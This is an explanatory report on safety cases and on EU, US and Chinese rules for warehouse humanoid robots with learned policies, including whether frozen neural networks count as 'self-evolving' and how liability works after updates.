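A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. Waymo uses one to decide whether a new version is ready, and later checks that decision against its crash statistics. UL 4600, a standard for autonomous products first published in 2020, describes what a safety case must cover. It was written mainly for driverless vehicles, but the approach also suits robots. The standard requires the developer to identify hazards, support each claim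 with evidence, get an independent assessment of the case and keep checking its assumptions after release, although it sets no maximum injury rate.

Take a hypothetical humanoid that carries totes in a warehouse, first in a fenced area and later among people. The main claim is that it causes at most one serious injury per million hours. Several smaller claims support it:

| Claim | Evidence in the fenced area | Evidence needed among people |
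|---|---|---|
| The robot can't walk into anyone | The gate unlocks only when the robot is sitting with its power off | Tests with people who walk, crouch and step out from behind shelves |
| A fall hurts nobody | The fence is strong enough, and no one outside it is within falling distance | The rate of falls and how often someone is close by |
| A dropped tote hurts nobody | The same fence | Grip tests with heavy and badly packed totes |
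| Helpers can clear a jam safely | The locked gate and records of its use | A reliable way to make the robot sit down first |

While the robot works inside a fenced area, the safety argument hardly depends on its policy, so most of the evidence still holds after a software update. Outside the fence, nearly every claim in that argument depends on the robot's cameras, walking controller or policy.

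The safety case can make the required evidence more manageable by splitting a rare injury into more frequent events. Suppose someone is close enough for the robot to fall on them 5% of the time, and one in ten such falls causes a serious injury. The rate of serious injuries from falls is then

$$\lambda_{\text{injury}} = \lambda_{\text{fall}} \times 0.05 \times 0.1.$$

To stay below one injury per million hours, the robot may fall at most once in 5,000 hours. By the rule of three, 15,000 hours without a fall would support that rate, and ten robots each working 6,000 hours a year inside the fence could log those hours in three months. Counting injuries directly would require three million hours, 200 times as many.

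The reduction depends on the two other numbers and on the assumption that falls are no more likely when people are near. That assumption is doubtful, because people bump into robots, make them stop abruptly and leave things on the floor. The calculation also allots the whole injury target to falls, leaving none for collisions and dropped totes, so the real requirement would be stricter.

After release, the developer has to check whether its earlier figures still hold. If the robots really fall once in 5,000 hours on average, the chance of two or more falls in the first 1,000 hours among people is less than 2%. Two falls that early would be a good reason to put the robots back behind the fence, even if nobody was hurt.

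## What the law requires before a learned robot is sold or used

Suppose a manufacturer outside the European Union sells a tote-carrying humanoid to a factory in Germany. A VLA picks up the totes, a learned controller keeps the robot upright, and a third neural network detects people and stops the robot when someone comes close. The manufacturer froze all three networks before the sale, so they no longer learn. No public authority has to approve this robot. The manufacturer assesses most of its safety itself, and EU law requires an outside assessment only for certain parts.

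### From the maker to the factory floor

The main law is the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, which replaces a 2006 directive on 20 January 2027. The maker must identify the robot's hazards, including those from foreseeable misuse. It must remove them by design where possible, use guards or protective devices for the rest, and warn users about any risk that remains. The maker must then compile a technical file, declare that the robot meets the law's essential requirements and attach the CE marking.

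The importer must check that the maker has done all this. An importer that sells the robot under its own brand takes on the maker's duties. The factory can also take them on if it connects the humanoid to a conveyor and a packing machine so that they work as a unit. The unit then counts as a new machine, and whoever assembled it has to assess it. The factory also has duties as an employer under workplace safety law.

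The regulation is hard to apply to general-purpose robots because it defines a machine as parts joined "for a specific application". A maker that does not specify the robot's job may be selling only "partly completed machinery", in which case the company that gives the robot a job has to complete the assessment. The regulation might not cover a household humanoid such as 1X's Neo at all. It excludes household appliances covered by EU rules on electrical or radio equipment, such as washing machines with Wi-Fi, and it is unclear whether a walking robot counts as a household appliance.

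Some of the essential requirements are hard for any humanoid to meet. A machine must be stable enough not to fall over, and it must not drop what it is holding when the power fails. When a typical humanoid loses power, it collapses and drops the tote it is carrying. A fence helps by keeping people away from the hazard, because the requirements apply only where the hazard exists. If current technology does not allow a maker to meet every objective, the regulation requires the maker to come as close as possible, but it gives no figure for how close.

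Authorities can demand a machine's source code if they need it to check compliance. But the regulation defines source code as software that is "unambiguous and understandable to humans", and the billions of numbers in a VLA don't fit that definition.

### When an outside body has to assess the robot

A *notified body* is an independent organisation that a member state has authorised to assess products. Annex I of the regulation lists the products that may need this assessment, and humanoids are not on the list. Part A of the annex covers machine-learning systems that perform a safety function and whose behaviour is "fully or partially self-evolving". A notified body must always assess these systems, but if they are built into a machine, it assesses only the systems. Part B includes devices that detect people. Makers can assess these devices themselves if they follow harmonised standards (standards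 recognised under EU law) that cover every relevant requirement.

For the humanoid, this works out roughly as follows:

| Part of the robot or its workplace | Who assesses it |
|---|---|
| VLA that moves totes behind a fence | The robot's maker |
| Light curtain from a supplier | The supplier if harmonised standards cover everything, otherwise a notified body |
| Person detector that keeps learning at work | A notified body |
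| Frozen person detector sold as a separate product | A notified body, until harmonised standards cover it |
| Frozen person detector built in by the robot's maker | Probably the robot's maker, but this is disputed |
| Frozen walking controller needed for a safe stop | Probably the robot's maker, but this is disputed |

Oddly, the same frozen person detector may need an outside assessment when a supplier sells it separately but not when the robot's maker builds it in, as its two rows in the table show. This is because Part B covers only detectors sold as products, while Part A also covers built-in systems, but only if they are self-evolving.

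### Whether a frozen network evolves

The VLA in the first row clearly doesn't perform a safety function, whether or not it learns, because its job is to move totes. The dispute is about networks that protect people.

On an ordinary reading, a frozen network doesn't evolve, because the same input and random numbers produce the same output a year later. *Control systems in the new regulation*, from the French technical publisher Techniques de l'Ingénieur, treats machine learning and self-evolving behaviour as separate properties. If every trained network were self-evolving, the second property would add nothing to the definition. The regulation also mentions a machine's "learning phase" and the "intended evolution" of its behaviour, which suggests changes after the sale.

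The testing company Intertek takes a broader view in *Self-Evolving Behaviour in Machinery*, which says that even pre-trained models may count if they adapt their behaviour during operation. Intertek earns money from assessments, so it would benefit from this reading. Intertek (2025) also acknowledges that the vast majority of deployed AI systems have fixed parameters, so the broad reading would greatly increase the number of systems that need a notified body.

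The purpose of the list gives the broad reading some support. One reason for putting a product in Part A is uncertainty about how to assess its risks. That uncertainty also applies to a frozen person detector, because its maker can't list every image in which it will miss someone.

The narrow reading seems to fit the wording better, but it leaves some cases unclear. A robot with frozen weights might store a map of the building and notes on its past mistakes, and then act differently the next day, which is closer to "partially self-evolving" behaviour. If the maker instead retrains the network at its own offices and sends out new weights, the robot has not changed itself, and the law's rules on modifications apply.

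The European Commission is preparing a guide to the regulation. IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* reports that on 5 November 2026 a group of experts endorsed four chapters of the Commission's guide, on cybersecurity, seats, vibration and overhead power lines. The drafters had not yet agreed on the text about AI safety functions. The guide will not be binding, so a court may have to interpret the regulation.

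### The AI Act after the July 2026 amendments

The EU's AI Act would originally have applied directly to the same safety systems. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, the Digital Omnibus on AI, has been in force since 27 July 2026 and moves machinery to a part of the AI Act where most duties for high-risk systems don't apply. Instead, the Commission must add requirements to the Machinery Regulation that reflect the AI Act's rules, including those on risk management, data quality, human oversight and the reporting of serious incidents. These requirements must apply by 2 August 2028.

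The change for machinery came at short notice and remained contentious for a long time, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI* by KAN, a German body that represents occupational safety interests in standardisation. EUROGIP, a French organisation that works on occupational risks, stresses in *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) that the Machinery Regulation's own requirements apply in the meantime. It adds that the reform's effect will depend on what the Commission writes.

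The 2028 requirements may also not apply to frozen networks. Under the AI Act, a safety component of a product is high-risk only if the law requires an outside assessment of that product. If the humanoid's built-in person detector does not count as "self-evolving", its maker can assess it without an outside body. The detector would then not be high-risk, and the 2028 requirements would not apply to it.

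Robots with self-evolving behaviour must stay within their defined task and movement space, and people must always be able to correct them. Their software-based safety systems must record data on safety-related decisions, and the maker must keep that data for a year. Chambers and Partners' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026), a legal guide, also lists logging and human intervention as duties for these robots. Injury investigators would want the same records from a detector that no longer learns.

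### Who answers for an update

A change made after the sale is a *substantial modification* if the manufacturer did not plan it, it creates a new hazard or increases a risk, and it requires new protection. The protection counts only if it is a guard or device that requires changes to the safety control system, or a measure that keeps the machine stable or strong enough. Anyone who makes such a change legally becomes the manufacturer and must assess the robot again. Private users who modify their own robots are exempt.

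Suppose the factory fine-tunes the VLA so that the robot can carry open tanks of hot liquid, a use the maker never intended. The factory takes over the maker's duties if the new use requires adding a light curtain connected to the robot's safety controller, but not if gloves and training would be enough to protect workers.

Updates that the maker planned are not substantial modifications, but the introduction to the European Union's *Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council on machinery* (2023) states that the original risk assessment should cover them. A maker can't test model weights that don't exist yet, but it can set limits that every later version must respect, such as a top speed, a maximum load and a list of permitted tasks, and show that the robot is safe within them. This works well for a fenced robot but badly for the person detector, because a speed limit gives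 little assurance that the next version will recognise someone who is crouching.

The robot must also keep a record of each version of its safety software for five years after the upload. This would help investigators work out which version was running when an accident happened.

### If the robot injures someone

The revised Product Liability Directive, (EU) 2024/2853, covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Member states must write it into national law by that date. Robots sold earlier remain under the 1985 directive.

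Suppose a new version of the person detector fails to recognise a crouching worker, and the humanoid breaks the worker's foot. Under the new directive, software is a product, so the worker can claim against both the robot's maker and the company that supplied the defective network. If the maker is outside the EU, the importer is liable as well. The maker can't escape liability by showing that the robot was safe when sold if a later update under the maker's control caused the defect, or if the maker failed to supply an update that the robot needed to stay safe.

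The worker still has to prove the injury, the defect and the link between them, but not that anyone was careless. Proving a defect in a neural network could be nearly impossible for an individual, so the directive helps in several ways:

- A court can order the maker to disclose evidence if the claim is plausible. If the maker refuses, the court presumes a defect.
- The court also presumes a defect if the robot broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of injury, or if it obviously malfunctioned in normal use.
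- If the technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the worker only has to show that a defect is likely.

The maker can try to rebut each presumption. It can also argue that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, although member states may restrict this defence. The maker of a learned robot would have trouble using it for an unexpected failure that testers could easily have checked for, such as one that occurs when a person is crouching.

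An injured person generally has three years to sue after learning of the damage, the defect and who is liable, but the Machinery Regulation requires data on the robot's safety decisions to be kept for only one year. The regulation also allows these data to be used only to show authorities that the robot complies, so a maker might argue that it need not give them to the injured person.

### The United States

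American law has no general procedure for approving a robot's behaviour before sale. In workplaces, the main duty falls on the employer, who must keep the workplace free of recognised hazards that are likely to cause death or serious physical harm. This requirement, known as the *general duty clause*, is part of the Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970 and is enforced by the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA). OSHA has no standard specifically for robots, but its rules on guarding machines and on cutting their power during maintenance apply to robots too.

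To penalise an employer under the general duty clause, OSHA has to show that the hazard was recognised and that a feasible way to reduce it existed. A published industry standard can help to prove both, even if it is voluntary. There is an American version of ISO 10218 for robot arms, but the standard on balancing robots is unfinished. An inspector therefore has less evidence to cite in a case about a humanoid, although the danger of a 60 kg machine falling on someone is hard to overlook.

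Employers must report a work-related death to OSHA within eight hours, and an amputation, loss of an eye or hospital admission within 24 hours. Researchers use the resulting severe injury reports to count robot accidents, but employers don't have to state in them whether a learned policy controlled the robot.

A household humanoid comes under the Consumer Product Safety Act. Its maker must tell the Consumer Product Safety Commission within 24 hours of learning that the robot has a defect that could create a substantial hazard. The commission can then seek a recall.

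State law mostly governs liability for injuries. Workers' compensation usually prevents employees from suing their employer, so an injured worker who sues often sues the robot's maker. In many states the worker has to show that a safer design was feasible. For a learned policy, that might require an expert who can say what different training would have changed. US law has no general counterpart to the EU's presumption for technically complex products.

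### China

Chinese companies make nearly all the world's humanoids, so China's rules affect the design of most of them. Chinese law separates mandatory national standards, marked GB, from recommended ones, marked GB/T. In early 2026 a standards committee under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology published a framework for humanoid robots and embodied AI. One of its six parts covers safety and ethics. The framework is a plan for writing standards, so it doesn't require makers to pass any safety test.

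General laws apply to humanoids as they do to presses and forklifts. The Civil Code makes a producer liable for injuries from a defective product. A producer that discovers a defect after the sale must stop selling the product, warn users or recall it. A company must report a work accident to the local authorities within an hour of its management learning of it. A Chinese maker that sells to the German factory must also meet the EU's requirements.

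### How the three systems compare

| | European Union | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before sale | Maker's own assessment; notified body for some safety systems | No general approval of the robot's behaviour | Mandatory standards where they exist; humanoid standards still in development |
| After an update | New assessment if the change is a substantial modification | Employer must keep the workplace safe; consumer defects must be reported | Producer must act on defects it discovers |
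| Reporting | Makers report non-compliant products that pose a risk; AI incident rules due by August 2028 | Employers report severe injuries; makers report hazardous consumer defects | Employers report work accidents |
| Liability | No need to prove fault; presumptions help with complex products | State law; the injured person usually has to prove the defect | Producer liable for defects |

The largest difference is in timing. The EU requires the maker to document the robot's safety before anyone uses it, while American law relies mainly on employers and on penalties and lawsuits after something has gone wrong. None of the three requires a maker to publish how many hours its robots have worked near people, which is needed to calculate an injury rate.

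### Too many rules or unclear ones

European machine makers have argued that the new rules arrive too early. IBF Solutions' *Joint industry statement on MR requirements* reports that four of their associations first asked to delay the rules on self-evolving systems by at least 24 months because the term was unclear. By early 2026 they had dropped this request without giving a reason and asked only for a delay to the cybersecurity rules. They estimated that complying with the cybersecurity rules would cost more than €1 million per platform architecture, and up to €5 million extra for certain manufacturers.

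If the €1 million figure is right, it adds €100 to the price of each robot in a series of 10,000 and €10,000 in a series of 100. Fixed costs like this mostly burden small makers and early products, which include most humanoids. But the figure comes from companies that wanted a delay, and it covers cybersecurity for machinery in general, not the assessment of a learned policy.

Others see the lack of clarity as the greater problem. The machine tool makers' association CECIMO warns in its *Request for postponement of the application of cybersecurity provisions* (2026) that companies and authorities may interpret some requirements differently. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) advises that, until harmonised standards exist, makers have to base their risk assessments on current technical standards and also consider the state of science to avoid liability. This is manageable for a conventional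 arm, but scientists don't agree on how much testing is enough for a learned person detector. A careful maker may therefore spend too much or stay out of the market, while a careless one goes ahead.

The minutes in the European Commission's *10th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2026) show that in April experts were still checking about 670 existing standards against the new law. They planned to add restrictions to standards that did not cover new requirements such as AI safety. The Commission foresaw no delay to the cybersecurity rules, while one manufacturers' representative suggested having a "Plan B".

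The European Trade Union Confederation opposed postponing outside assessments, arguing that a delay would itself create uncertainty and lead to more unsafe machines, IBF Solutions reports. It also said companies that had not prepared since the rules were announced would not use extra time to prepare. Social Europe's *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers* calls the wait until August 2028 a "two-year limbo" and points out that standards can't create protections that the law doesn't guarantee. The makers and the unions disagree about the date, but both have reason to want the Commission to define "self-evolving" soon.

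Speed, reliability and the cost of human help explain the slow adoption of humanoids in factories better than the law does. If approval before sale were the main obstacle, American factories should be well ahead of European ones. Deployments so far are only a rough test, but they show no such lead. Figure's robots have worked at BMW in South Carolina only in pilots, and BMW is running similar trials in Leipzig. Agility's Digit works under a commercial contract in Georgia, but it averaged only about 200 totes a day there. The rules could matter more once robots perform well enough to work outside fences, because the maker will then have to show that a neural network reliably detects people.
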